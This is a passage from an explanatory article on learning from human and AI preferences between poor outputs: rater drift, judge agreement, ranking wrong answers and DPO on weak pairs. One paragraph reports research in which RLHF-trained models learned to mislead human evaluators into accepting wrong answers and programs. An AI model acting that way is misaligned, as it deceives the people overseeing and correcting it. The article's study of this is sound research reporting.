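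In the fixed-threshold model, a thumbs up or down carried 0.0177 units of information about an output 4 units below the threshold. When 30% of outputs pass, a typical verdict carries about twelve times as much (0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 units). But this gain requires knowing what the threshold was when the verdict was given. A percentile schedule records the threshold, but raters whose standards shift usually don't report their new standard.

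A moving standard also needs a way to rank responses. Time spent upright is easy to measure, but a person grading essays has to compare each one with earlier ones from memory. If every attempt is equally bad, none beats the others, so none earns a reward.

### Rating a response alone or beside another

If raters judge each response partly against others they have seen, changing which responses they see should change their ratings. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, collected ratings and comparisons of the same responses from Alpaca-7B, a small language model. Thirteen people on Mechanical Turk rated single responses from 1 to 7. Thirteen others saw the responses in pairs and picked the better one or called them equal. The researchers combined three people's judgments of each item and converted the ratings into preferences, so that a response rated 5 beat one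 rated 4.

The two formats disagreed on 59% of 500 pairs. Unrelated verdicts with the same mix of wins and ties would have disagreed on 67%. On 45% of the pairs, one format produced a tie and the other a preference. The formats favoured opposite responses on 14%, which is about a third of the pairs on which both picked a winner. The AI judge GPT-3.5-Turbo was about as inconsistent, with 58% disagreement on 42,000 pairs.

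The difference in format doesn't fully explain this. The ratings and comparisons came from different people, and people disagree even when they use the same format. A fourth person's comparisons matched the majority of three others only 63% of the time, with half credit when only one side called a tie. Also, about 80% of the ratings were above 4, so most of the responses weren't bad.

One of the published examples does involve two failures, and which one ranked higher depended on whether people rated them separately or compared them. The task was to write a fill-in-the-blank question about two people, using the word "peeling", and neither response contained a blank. People who rated the responses separately gave the first a 4 and the second a 2, mostly because the second broke more of the instructions. Two out of three people who compared them preferred the second. One of them liked that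 it turned the task into a riddle and found the first boring.

Bansal and colleagues also tried an intermediate format, in which judges saw both responses side by side and gave each a mark from 1 to 7. They don't say whether these judges were people or a language model. These marks ranked the responses differently from the separate ratings on 58% of 500 pairs, even though both used the same scale. The researchers suggest that judges attend to different qualities when they see two responses. But some of the disagreement must be noise, so a fair test would also measure how often two rounds of separate ratings disagree.

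The difference between ratings and comparisons also appeared after training. The researchers trained one reward model on GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings and another on its comparisons, and used each to pick the best of 64 responses. Human judges then compared the picks with answers from an older OpenAI model. Randomly chosen responses won 33.9% of the time, those picked with the ratings model 39.2%, and those picked with the comparisons model 45.1%. When human judges instead rated each answer separately, both reward models improved the win rate by only 4 to 5 points, and the comparisons model was no longer ahead.

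### Combining marks from different stages

If people's standards shift during training, their marks are less likely to cluster at the bottom of the scale, but the same mark then means different things at different stages. *Pref-GUIDE* (Ji and Chen, 2025) examined scores from 50 people who had moved a control between −1 and 1 while watching agents learn three video games. The researchers compared nearly identical clips from different times in a session and found that the same person had often given them very different scores. They suspect that people reward exploration at first and later expect the agent to pursue the goal. Lapses of attention could produce similar differences.

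Ji and Chen therefore compared scores only within five-second windows, during which a person's standard should hardly change. They turned the ten scores in each window into 45 comparisons and counted differences smaller than 5% of the scale as ties. Agents trained on these comparisons beat agents trained on the raw scores in all three games when the feedback came from the 15 people who had done best on cognitive tests. Removing the five-second limit made performance worse, which supports the idea that scores given far apart in time aren't comparable. With feedback from all 50 people, the method did slightly worse than raw scores in one game until the researchers combined different people's judgments.

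Suppose a developer pools early and late marks from a rater who gives a 3 to work at the learner's usual level, and one grade more or less for each unit of latent quality above or below it. Early on, the usual level is −4, and outputs with qualities of −5, −4 and −3 get marks of 2, 3 and 4. Later the usual level is −2, and outputs with qualities of −3, −2 and −1 also get 2, 3 and 4. The average mark is 3 both times, so a chart of average ratings would show no progress. The early output of quality −3 got a 4, while the later output of quality −2 got only a 3, although it was better. A straight line fitted to all six marks rises by only 0.4 grades per unit of quality, although the rater used a full grade per unit at both stages. A reward model trained on the pooled marks would therefore undervalue real improvements.

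Comparing outputs only within each stage avoids these errors, but then no comparison directly shows that the later outputs are better. The developer can fix this by having people compare some early outputs with late ones, or rate some early outputs again. In the example, the output of quality −3 gets a 4 the first time and a 2 the second time, so the standard has risen by two points. Adding 2 to all the later ratings puts the six outputs back on one scale.

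Marks are noisy, so one repeated output isn't enough to measure a shift in the rater's standard. If a single mark has a standard deviation of one grade, 20 repeated outputs measure the shift with a standard error of about 0.3 grades. The developer should repeat outputs that are likely to get middling marks both times, because an output could get a 1 both times even if the standard had changed a lot. The repeats should be mixed in with new outputs and left unlabelled.

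Developers can also try to prevent drift by showing raters a fixed example, or anchor, for each grade, such as a clip that always counts as a 2. But if the anchor for a 2 is better than anything the learner can do, every output gets a 1 again. Early in training, the lower anchors therefore have to come from the learner's own failures.

Correcting the marks by a fixed amount works only if the rater has just become stricter. If the rater has started to value different things, as Ji and Chen suspect, clips of aimless exploration may lose two grades when shown again, while clips of a failed but direct attempt gain one. No single correction fits both, so the developer needs new judgments of the old outputs.

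## Can judges tell a bad output from a worse one?

A comparison is useful only if the judge can see which output is better. The calculation with two bad essays assumed that a judge notices a one-unit gap as easily between terrible essays as between decent ones. Studies of people, simulated judges and language models suggest that this is true for some kinds of output but not others.

### Comparing a beginner's failures

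In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues used people's comparisons of short video clips to train agents to control simulated robots and play Atari games. The first clips showed an untrained policy acting at random. Comparisons of these clips made up a quarter of the total for the robots and the first 500 of 5,500 for the games.

Most of the judges were contractors who knew nothing about the training method. They watched two clips, each lasting one to two seconds, and picked the one in which better things happened, or answered "tie" or "can't tell". They typically answered in 3 to 5 seconds. Each task needed several hundred to several thousand comparisons, which took between 30 minutes and 5 hours. The researchers trained the reward model to give tied clips an equal chance of winning and discarded the pairs marked "can't tell". They assumed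 that a judge answers at random 10% of the time, because people make some mistakes however obvious the better clip is.

Written instructions helped the contractors rank failures. The Hopper, a one-legged robot, had to move right, so moving left counted as worse than staying put. If two robots did about equally well at this, the one with the higher body won. When the task was to keep a pendulum upright, the researchers expected many ties in which both pendulums had fallen, since no judge could rank two indistinguishable failures. They also expected many "can't tell" answers in which a pendulum was off the screen.

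With 700 comparisons per task, the robots performed nearly as well as robots trained on the true reward. Human comparisons were typically 50% to 100% as efficient as those of a simulated judge that knew the true reward, and on one task they were better. Each robot task had only one human run, and one of the researchers supplied the judgments for two of the tasks. The experiment measured how well the learners performed after training, but not how often contractors picked the better of two early clips. However, the learners had no other guidance, so people must have given usable information while the learners' behaviour was still bad.

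How well a judge can tell a bad output from a worse one depends heavily on what the judge can see, as the Atari driving game Enduro shows. The aim is to pass other cars, but a random driver hardly ever passes one. Early clips therefore seldom differ in score, so a simulated judge that compares scores can seldom tell which clip is better. Human judges rewarded any progress towards passing a car, and the learner trained on their comparisons did better than one trained by a standard method on the actual game score.

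In Qbert, a character hops between blocks to change their colour while avoiding enemies. The learner trained on human comparisons never got past the first level, but the one trained on the simulated judge's comparisons eventually played almost as well as one trained on the score. The contractors had played each game for five minutes before judging, but the researchers suspect that short clips of Qbert were still confusing. Across the Atari games, the researchers found that longer clips were often easier to compare because they gave more context. Longer clips also take more time to watch, so the researchers chose the shortest length at which judges no longer spent most of their time working out what was happening.

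Christiano and colleagues preferred comparisons to scores mainly because they had found comparisons much easier for people to give consistently, but they reported no measurements of this. To test the two formats, they trained one reward model on a simulated judge's comparisons and another on the exact total reward of each clip. In the robot tasks, comparisons worked much better even though exact totals contain more information, probably because the totals varied widely in size and were hard to predict. In Atari, where the researchers had reduced each reward to little more than its sign, neither format was consistently better. Because the feedback was simulated and free of errors, these results don't show how well people score or compare bad clips.

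### Declining to choose

People who see two failures may not want to choose between them. In *B-Pref*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) trained simulated robots using simulated judges with various human habits. Every judge had access to the true reward of each clip. One always picked the clip with the higher total reward. Another skipped a pair if both totals were below a threshold, and a third called a tie if the totals were close. Two others sometimes picked the worse clip.

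On the difficult task of teaching a four-legged robot to walk, the judges that skipped pairs or called ties produced better learners than the perfect judge. Ties may have helped because the perfect judge declares a winner even when the difference is trivial. Under the Bradley-Terry model, consistent wins imply a large gap, so the reward model learns to exaggerate small differences. It is less clear why skipping helped, since it discarded correct answers. Judges that gave wrong answers often produced much worse learners, which suggests that a person who can't see a difference should say so instead of guessing.

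The skipping rule was also milder than it sounds, because the threshold moved with the learner:

threshold = 0.1 × *R* × *H* / *T*

Here *R* is the learner's current average reward per episode, and *T* and *H* are the numbers of steps in an episode and a clip. Suppose an episode lasts 1,000 steps and a clip lasts 50. If the learner averages a reward of 200 per episode, a typical clip earns 10 and the threshold is 1, so the judge compares two clips that earn 2 and 3. Once the learner averages 800, the threshold is 4 and the judge skips the same two clips. The judge did not skip every pair that a user would find unacceptable. Early in training, that could have meant skipping all of them. The robots had also practised varied movements before the judging began, so their first clips differed more than random twitching would.

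Some datasets of human judgments set a fixed quality threshold for comparisons. In *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a public dataset, annotators could mark "Neither response is valid" if both responses were so bad that picking a winner seemed pointless. Both had to deserve an overall score of 1 or 2, and the annotator's explanation had to begin by saying they were equally unhelpful. The rule makes sense if most responses are decent. If a model produces only bad responses, it could remove nearly every comparison, including those between a 1 and a 2.

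### What "both are bad" votes conceal

Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a public website, had a similar choice. They wrote a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models, and voted for one of them, for a tie, or for "both are bad". Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analysed 1.8 million of these votes from May 2023 to August 2024. Of these, 17.0% were "both are bad" and 18.7% were ties. Among pairs of models that hadn't changed during the period, the weakest third received "both are bad" in 20.4% of votes and the strongest third in 14.5%.

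A "both are bad" vote doesn't show whether the visitor thought one answer was worse, because the button replaces the choice between them. But a change in voters' standards provides some indirect evidence. For the same pair of unchanged models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.91 percentage points a month in 2024, or about 14 points over the seven and a half months in the data. Almost all of these votes replaced votes for one of the answers, while the share of ties stayed level. Differences in prompts and changes to the website did not explain the rise.

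Visitors who switched to rejecting both answers would probably have favoured the stronger model about as often as those who still chose. If their earlier choices had been random, removing them would have raised the stronger model's share of the remaining choices by roughly 4 points, from about 66.5%. The share showed no trend, and the 95% interval for its change over the period was −1.9 to 1.9 points. This result applies to answers that had just fallen below a rising standard, and the very worst answers may be harder to rank.

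Chen and colleagues suggest asking judges which answer in each pair is better and whether each answer is acceptable. A developer would still have the comparison, and would also know when both outputs failed.

A tie is a poor way to record "both are bad", because it trains the reward model to treat the two answers as equally good. Even an ordinary tie may not mean the answers are equally good. In *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied three sets of human votes from the same platform in which 30–40% were draws. Ignoring draws when updating the models' ratings made the ratings slightly better at predicting later votes, with average relative gains of 0.5% to 3.0% across four rating systems. They also had GPT-4.1 grade 3,000 of the prompts for difficulty and objectivity. Draws were 37% more likely on the easiest prompts and 35% more likely on the most objective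 ones, presumably because both models often succeeded. Draws were not significantly more likely on difficult prompts. The analysis doesn't separate "both are bad" from other draws, so it can't show how often two failures looked equally bad.

### How far people agree

People often agree that an output is bad. In *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model* (2024), 15 Korean speakers scored model answers from 1 to 5, with two people scoring each answer. The two gave the same score only 52.2% of the time, and they agreed most often on the lowest score and least often on the highest. As with the rejected freelance projects, much of the agreement on bad outputs can arise simply because judges can't score below the bottom of the scale.

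On the five-grade scale used in the earlier calculation, two judges would give the essay of quality −4 the same grade about 86% of the time. They would agree on an essay of quality 0, in the middle of the scale, only about 20% of the time, even though their impressions of it would be no noisier.

Agreement on comparisons matters more for ranking failures. When Mazeika and colleagues' evaluators compared two deliverables, they seldom favoured opposite ones, although clients would have rejected nearly all the work. *Comparing Bad Apples to Good Oranges* (2024) had people compare responses to different instructions. In one example, each response had already lost to a better answer to its own instruction, but people still had a clear preference because only one of the two answered its question. Across all the comparisons in the study, two people agreed 67.5% of the time on average. This figure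 includes many pairs of good enough responses, because a response that loses one comparison isn't necessarily bad.

Judges seem to be more consistent when the gap between two outputs is larger, whatever the level of quality. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated a total of 75 comparisons of AI responses after three days. They chose the same side again 73.9% of the time when they had first called one response "much better", but only 58.6% of the time when they had called it "slightly better". The researchers left the "slightly better" pairs out when they tested models. If early outputs differ only slightly, a developer should expect similar inconsistency even from careful judges.

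However, judges may disagree about which answer is better even when one model is much more capable than the other. *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (2024) found very low agreement among well-intentioned people with clear guidelines who judged open-ended answers, whether the models were close in ability or far apart. People may value different things in such answers, in which case they would disagree even if everyone read the answers perfectly.

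Comparisons may still be the better format for subjective work. In *Tailoring Vaccine Messaging with Common-Ground Opinions* (2024), crowdworkers judged how well messages addressed a reader's particular opinion. They agreed on 57.3% of direct comparisons but only 44.2% of separate scores, partly because scoring produced ties in 19.5% of pairs, compared with 8.5% for direct comparison. None of these studies selected messages or answers for being poor, so they don't show how much agreement falls as outputs get worse.

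### Language models as judges of wrong answers

Studies of AI judges test this more directly, because researchers can generate thousands of wrong answers and measure how wrong each one is. In *Varying Shades of Wrong*, Yao, Ding and colleagues (2024) wanted to create training data for problems with no correct answers available. They had Llama 3 8B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o answer each question ten times, then removed the correct answers. The same models then compared pairs of wrong answers ("wrong-over-wrong" pairs) and judged which, if either, was less wrong.

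The researchers used four tasks, each with its own measure of how wrong an answer was. In Knowledge Crosswords, a model had to fill three blanks consistently with all the stated facts, and an answer with two correct blanks was less wrong than an answer with one. Another task was to find the shortest path through a network. If the shortest possible path had length 5, a path of length 8 was less wrong than one of length 11. For short biographies, the measure was the percentage of statements that Wikipedia passages supported. For multiple-choice questions about common sense, another AI model estimated how plausible each option was. These measures are imperfect, and the one for paths, for instance, ignores the quality of the reasoning.

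Averaged over models and methods, the judges put 55.3% of pairs in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing. They did best on crosswords, at 57.8%, and worst on common sense, at 52.2%. The best method reached 70.9% by having GPT-4o score five answers at a time from 0 to 5 and keeping only the 10% of pairs with the largest differences in score.

| How GPT-4o judged the answers | Pairs kept | Correct order |
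|---|---|---|
| Scores | All | 39.3% |
| Scores | Half with the largest gaps | 64.1% |
| Scores | Tenth with the largest gaps | 70.9% |
| Comparisons | All | 56.2% |
| Comparisons | Same verdict in both orders, about 60% | 62.4% |

Yao and colleagues conclude that scoring answers in batches and keeping only pairs with a large score gap works better than pairwise comparison. Most of the advantage comes from discarding pairs. When they kept every pair, scoring did much worse than comparison, because GPT-4o often gave two wrong answers the same score, which counted as an error. When each method kept about half of its pairs, the two methods were almost equally accurate.

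Scoring several answers together made little difference. In a test on two of the tasks, accuracy on the tenth of pairs with the largest score gaps was 71.0% when GPT-4o scored answers one at a time and 72.3% when it scored five together. Discarding most of the pairs may be worthwhile when wrong answers are easy to generate. Ten wrong answers to a question make 45 pairs, so keeping a tenth leaves four or five per question on average.

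The advantage of scoring also disappeared when Yao and colleagues tried harder problems, using a wider set of network problems and some chess puzzles. Comparisons that gave the same verdict in both orders were right 58.5% of the time on average, while scores with the largest gaps were right 55.0%.

Models were worse at judging their own failures. GPT-4o's accuracy was about a fifth lower on its own wrong answers than on those of the other two models, whether it scored or compared them. With the large-gap scoring method, it correctly ordered fewer than 59% of its own pairs on every task. Llama 3 8B, a much weaker model, reached 64.9% accuracy on GPT-4o's answers overall. A policy that ranks its own failures may therefore produce less reliable pairs than a separate judge would.

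Judges that solved more of the original problems were also better at ranking wrong answers to them. All the judges were models from 2024 or earlier, and the best current models would probably do better. But if the relationship still holds, AI judges will be least reliable on problems they can't solve, which are often the ones where every output is poor.

### The worst pairs

The crosswords also show that a difference of one correct blank can be harder to detect when both answers are worse. When GPT-4o's scores for two answers were among the furthest apart, it correctly ranked an answer with two correct blanks above an answer with one 86.7% of the time, but ranked one correct blank above none only 52.9% of the time. Perhaps a single correct blank is easy to miss among so many errors.

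If judgments had independent errors and were each right 86.7% of the time, a majority of three would be right about 95% of the time. If they were each right only 52.9% of the time, the developer would need about 800 of them for the same reliability. Asking one AI judge 800 times would not help much, because it would tend to repeat the same mistakes.

People might do better or worse than GPT-4o on these pairs. The robot clips suggest that bad outputs are easier to rank when the judge has an explicit, visible criterion, such as how far the robot moved. A judge can't see that a wrong answer has one correct blank without already knowing the solution. Similarly, a programmer may have to read the code to rank two timetable programs that both crash.

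### Wrong answers that look better

Judges can also make systematic mistakes, which do not average out. Suppose one answer to a mathematics problem makes real progress and then stops, while another presents a complete, confident and worthless proof. The first is closer to being right, but a hurried judge may prefer the second. We can describe such a judge by adding one term to the Bradley-Terry model:

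P(prefers the better answer) = 1 / (1 + exp(*s* − *g*))

Here *g* is the true gap in quality, and *s* is how strongly the worse answer's appearance attracts the judge. If *g* is 3 and *s* is 1, the judge picks the better answer 88% of the time. If both answers are wrong and *g* is only 0.5, with *s* still at 1, this falls to 38%. Asking more people with the same bias makes the result worse, and a majority of nine picks the better answer only about 22% of the time.

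*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) provides evidence that training can increase this kind of error. The researchers trained language models to answer questions and write programs, and had people evaluate the results. When the reward was imperfect, the models learned to exploit human weaknesses and persuade evaluators even when the output was wrong. The researchers then rewarded answers only if they were correct, and programs only if they passed every test. The explanations that came with the answers were now generally unconvincing, and evaluators tended to choose "unsure". For programs, evaluators became more confident, and their confidence better matched whether the programs were correct.

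These models are from 2024, but the mechanism could affect any policy that starts out producing poor work. If early judges prefer failures that look finished, the next batch will contain more of them, which will make later judging harder. Appearance can also be no guide to which failure is less wrong. Yao and colleagues tried always choosing the longer of two wrong answers, on the theory that more detailed reasoning comes closer to a solution, but this rule was right slightly less than half the time.

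Developers can test whether judges can tell a bad output from a worse one by using pairs whose true order is known. They could take a failed program, remove a part that works, and add a tidy interface and a false success message. They would then ask judges which version is closer to working, without saying how either was made. With 100 such pairs, each judged once by a different person, guessing would give about 50 correct answers, with a standard error of 5. A score of 60 would suggest that judges tend to pick the better version, and 40 would suggest that the polish misleads them.

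## Can a model get better by learning from pairs of poor outputs?

Judges can put some pairs of wrong answers in the right order, but this helps only if a model improves by training on such pairs. Researchers usually train with DPO, which keeps a frozen copy of the starting model, π₀, and adjusts the policy π to increase the margin

*m* = β log [π(chosen) / π₀(chosen)] − β log [π(rejected) / π₀(rejected)]

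where β is a constant. A smaller β lets the policy move further from the copy. The margin takes the place of the quality gap in the Bradley-Terry formula, and each update moves the policy's parameters along

∇ log π(chosen) − ∇ log π(rejected)

The first term has the same effect as supervised fine-tuning on the chosen response, and the second does the opposite of fine-tuning on the rejected one. The effects of anything the two responses share, such as a mistake they both make, tend to cancel.

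Researchers have tested learning from pairs of poor outputs mostly on small models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The preference labels came from AI judges, reward models, automatic checks or the relative sizes of the models that wrote the responses. The results therefore show what a model can learn from preferences, but not whether people's preferences would be equally useful.

### Training on wrong answers alone

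Yao and colleagues used DPO to train Llama 3 8B on 4,000 wrong-over-wrong pairs per run. GPT-4o labelled the pairs in three ways: by comparing the two answers, by scoring each answer and keeping the half of pairs with the largest score gaps, and by scoring and keeping only the top tenth. A fourth set of labels came from automatic measures of how wrong each answer was. The researchers tried each kind of label on Llama's own wrong answers and on a mixture that included answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, giving eight results per task.

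| Task | Correct before training | After wrong-over-wrong pairs | After right-over-wrong pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 2.7% | 4.3–12.9% | Not tested |
| Shortest paths | 14.2% | 17.9–30.3% | 15.3–26.8% |
| Knowledge crosswords | 55.5% | 56.5–62.7% | 78.7–80.5% |
| Common sense | 66.9% | 66.0–69.8% | 69.2–71.1% |

Accuracy rose in 30 of the 32 cases, although no training pair contained a correct answer. On one test question, the shortest path had length 4 and the original Llama gave a path of length 6. After learning to prefer shorter paths, the model could find one of length 5 or the correct one.

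The best results for biographies and paths used the mixture of three models' answers and the pairs with the largest score gaps. Llama still reached 29.2% on paths when trained only on its own wrong answers. A biography counted as correct if Wikipedia passages supported more than 90% of its statements, so the jump from 2.7% to 12.9% depends on that threshold. Among biographies that still failed, the share of supported statements rose from 53.2% to between 61.9% and 69.5%.

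The test sets were small, with about 62 questions for most tasks and 38 for paths. Changes of one to three points on common sense could easily be due to chance, but the doubling on paths is less likely to be.

When pairs with a correct answer were available, they usually worked better. Yao and colleagues tried both kinds of pair on three tasks. The best set-up with right-over-wrong pairs gained 13.4 points on average, compared with about 6 for wrong-over-wrong pairs. Most of that difference came from the crosswords. On the path problems, wrong-over-wrong pairs did slightly better, perhaps because Llama solved so few of them that its correct answers covered only the easiest.

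The improvement hardly transferred to new tasks. Yao and colleagues took the models trained on common sense and on shortest paths and tested them on a different common-sense benchmark and on maximum-flow problems, which involve networks, as shortest-path problems do. Accuracy rose by an average of 0.2 points. The wrong answers to the flow problems came closer to the right values, so the models had learned something general about the task even though they didn't solve more of the problems.

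Training also failed to help on medical questions and rarely helped on college science problems, where the researchers had no measure of how wrong an answer was. Accuracy on the science problems fell from 10.5% to as low as 6.8%. The choice of algorithm mattered too. When Yao and colleagues tried four alternatives to DPO on shortest paths without tuning their settings, one collapsed in all six set-ups, another in four, and the other two made the model worse.

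### Why more accurate labels did not help much

Across the four tasks, Yao and colleagues found only a weak link between the share of correctly ordered pairs and how much less wrong the answers became, and no significant link between that share and accuracy. On the shortest-path task, training on perfectly ordered pairs of Llama's own answers raised accuracy to 18.2%. Training on GPT-4o's labels for the pairs with the largest score gaps raised it to 29.2%, although only 65.2% of those labels were right.

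It matters which response in each pair is labeled as better. At the start of DPO training, swapping the chosen and rejected responses exactly reverses the update, so right and wrong labels partly cancel. If a fraction *p* of the labels are right and the mistakes are random, the average update is 2*p* − 1 times as strong as with perfect labels. When 65% of the labels are right, this factor is 0.3, and the model may still move in the right direction, only more slowly. At 50%, the average update is zero. Systematic mistakes, such as a preference for polished failures, don't cancel like this.

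The two sets of path labels differed in how their pairs were selected as well as in accuracy. GPT-4o's set kept only the tenth of pairs with the largest score gaps, while the perfectly ordered set could include pairs in which one path was barely shorter than the other. A few wrong labels may harm training less than many pairs whose paths are nearly the same length.

Part of the gain may be unrelated to how the pairs are ordered. For example, any practice on these questions might make the model's answers more usable. Training on randomly ordered pairs would measure this. Chance could also have hidden a real link between label accuracy and results, since the researchers searched 81 combinations of training settings using validation sets as small as the test sets. On biographies, where the measure of quality is finest, more accurate labels clearly led to better results.

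### Learning from responses worse than the model's own

In Yao and colleagues' experiments, Llama could learn from wrong answers by stronger models. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* goes further and claims that a model can improve by learning from pairs in which even the chosen response is no better than what the model already writes, as long as the rejected response is worse than the chosen one. Its first controlled experiment tests this with an easily counted feature, the number of bold headings in a response.

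Llama 3.2 3B initially wrote 5.9 bold headings per response. The researchers pretended that more headings were better and trained copies of the model on responses with different numbers of them.

| Training | Bold headings per response afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| Imitate responses with 9 headings | 24.6 |
| Imitate responses with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| Imitate responses with 2 headings | 2.9 |
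| Prefer 3 headings to 2 | 81.1 |
| Prefer 2 headings to 3 | 1.1 |
| Prefer one response with 3 headings to another with 3 | 6.1 |

Training the model to imitate responses with 3 headings reduced the number of headings it wrote, as expected. Training it to prefer responses with 3 headings over responses with 2 raised the number to 81.1, and the model turned nearly every word into a heading. Reversing the preference had the opposite effect, and pairs with equal numbers of headings had almost none, so the change depended on which response had more headings. The model learned from the pairs that more headings were better, but not how many were enough. This is harmless for a quality such as correctness, where more is always better, but too much of most stylistic features makes a response worse.

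The second experiment used real differences in quality. Llama 3.1 8B was trained to prefer its own answers to those of the smaller Llama 3.2 3B, and its average on eight benchmarks rose from 63.9 to 64.3. Training it to imitate its own answers instead lowered the average to 62.7, and training it to prefer the smaller model's answers lowered it to 63.2. The gain was small, but the training used no answers better than those the model could already give.

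The main experiment started from Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an open model that had already gone through supervised fine-tuning. For about 265,000 prompts, the researchers paired a response from a small model with one from an even smaller model, and always labelled the larger model's response as chosen. They compared the results with those from training on the original Tülu 3 preference data, for which GPT-4o had judged responses from much stronger models.

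| Preference data | Chosen model's own average | Tülu's average after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 data | – | 63.0 |

These are averages over 11 benchmarks, most of them scored automatically. Training on the best weak pairs matched training on data that had cost about $10,000 in GPT-4o judgments alone. Model size was a reasonable substitute for a judge, since GPT-4o agreed with the size-based labels on 80.5% of pairs. Using GPT-4o's labels for the same responses gave an average of 62.9. The recipe also worked on a second model, OLMo-2-7B-SFT, raising its average from 50.0 to 55.0, compared with 54.8 for its original preference data.

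Qwen 2.5 3B, which wrote the preferred responses in the best pair, was weaker than Tülu on average but not at everything. It scored 63.1 on a benchmark of competition mathematics, about twice Tülu's 31.2, so Tülu may have learned mathematics from a model that was better at it. Qwen 2.5 1.5B provides a cleaner test because it was weaker than Tülu on nine of the 11 benchmarks. After training on its responses, Tülu improved on eight of those nine, although some of the gains were under one point. For example, Tülu went from 76.0 to 79.8 on grade-school arithmetic, even though Qwen 2.5 1.5B scored only 66.2.

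### How large the gap should be

To find out how the quality gap affects learning, the researchers built 21 datasets from every pairing of seven Qwen 2.5 models, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. GPT-4o scored 10,000 responses from each model on a scale from 1 to 5. Tülu's performance after training rose with the average score gap until the gap reached about 0.55, then levelled off. The original Tülu 3 data fitted the same curve.

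Improving the chosen responses helped until the model writing them was about as good as Tülu, but added little beyond that. Responses from Qwen 2.5 1.5B, a much weaker model than Tülu, produced smaller gains than the quality gap between chosen and rejected responses alone would predict. Supervised fine-tuning helped only when the responses came from models stronger than Tülu. Even fine-tuning on the 72-billion-parameter model's responses helped less than DPO with chosen responses from the 3-billion-parameter model, though Tülu had already been trained on strong demonstrations and may have had less to gain from more of them.

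Training on two of the datasets made Tülu worse. These datasets paired responses from the 72-billion-parameter model with responses from the 32- and 14-billion-parameter models, so both responses in each pair were much better than Tülu's own. During training, Tülu became less likely to produce either response, and the researchers suspect that it was unlearning good behaviour.

The student can also learn flaws from the difference between the two models. Tülu's average on six safety benchmarks fell from 93.2 to 85.5 after training on pairs in which responses from Qwen 2.5 3B were chosen over those from Qwen 2.5 1.5B. Most of the loss was in resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. The 3B model is easier to jailbreak than the 1.5B model, so the "chosen" responses came from the model with the weaker resistance. Training on the original Tülu 3 data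 also lowered the average, to 87.3.

### Why two weak teachers can point towards the truth

The paper also includes a proof for a much simpler learner, a logistic-regression classifier. Each input *x* is a list of *d* independent, normally distributed numbers, and its true label depends on which side of a plane it falls. We can represent the truth as an arrow θ* at right angles to that plane, and every model as an arrow of its own. A model is wrong about the inputs that fall between its plane and the true one, so its accuracy depends only on the angle between the arrows:

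accuracy = 1 − angle / 180°

A student learns from two teachers, one stronger than the other. For each input, training makes the stronger teacher's label more likely and the weaker teacher's label less likely, so the student doesn't change when the teachers agree. The update for one input is (*y*_c − *y*_r)*x*, where *y*_c and *y*_r are the stronger and weaker teachers' labels, 0 or 1. Averaged over all inputs, a teacher's label times *x* is proportional to that teacher's arrow scaled to length 1, so the student moves, on average, in the direction θ_c − θ_r, the stronger teacher's arrow minus the weaker one's.

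Suppose the truth is the arrow (1, 0) and the student is (0.8, 0.6), which makes it 80% accurate. The stronger teacher is (0.6, 0.8), with 70% accuracy, and the weaker one is (0.28, 0.96), with 59%. If the student adds the stronger teacher's arrow to its own, it reaches (1.4, 1.4) and its accuracy falls to 75%. If it instead adds the difference between the teachers, (0.32, −0.16), it reaches (1.12, 0.44) and its accuracy rises to 88%. All three models' arrows point too far upwards, the weaker teacher's most of all, so subtracting that arrow removes some of the error the student shares.

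This doesn't work for every pair of teachers. Write α₀, α_c and α_r for the cosines of the angles between the truth and the student, the stronger teacher and the weaker teacher. Let *e*₀ be the part of the student's arrow at right angles to the truth, and *e*_Δ the same part of the difference between the teachers. A small step improves the student if

(α_c − α_r)(1 − α₀²) > α₀ (*e*₀ · *e*_Δ)

The left side grows with the gap between the teachers and shrinks as the student gets better. The right side measures how much the difference between the teachers reinforces the student's existing errors. In the example, the left side is 0.115 and the right side is −0.077, so the condition holds. If the weaker teacher is instead (0.28, −0.96), which is as accurate as the original but errs downwards, the right side becomes 0.845. Adding the difference then lowers the student's accuracy to 64%, because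 preferring the stronger teacher amplifies the student's mistake even though that teacher is still better than the weaker one.

With many dimensions, randomly chosen errors are nearly at right angles to one another, so the right side is usually small. For a student with 80% accuracy and teachers with 70% and 60%, the theorem guarantees that at least 90% of teacher pairs will help if there are more than 2,000 dimensions, but the improvement may be small. If all three models' errors are exactly at right angles, accuracy can rise from 80% to at most about 80.2%, because subtracting the weaker teacher also adds its errors in reverse. If training continues indefinitely, accuracy falls to about 57%, below that of either teacher.

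The student does much better when the two teachers make similar errors. If the teachers' errors point in the same direction, at right angles to the student's, they mostly cancel and the student can reach about 87%. Two models from the same family probably make many of the same mistakes, which may be one reason pairing them works. The theorem explains how learning from two weak teachers is possible, but it can't predict the size of the gain for a language model, which is far more complicated than this classifier.

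### Does the chosen response matter more than the gap?

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, appear to reach the opposite conclusion, that DPO depends mainly on the quality of the chosen responses. They also trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT, which makes the two results unusually easy to compare. They scored several responses to each prompt with a reward model, then used the scores to vary the quality of the chosen response separately from the quality gap between the chosen and rejected responses.

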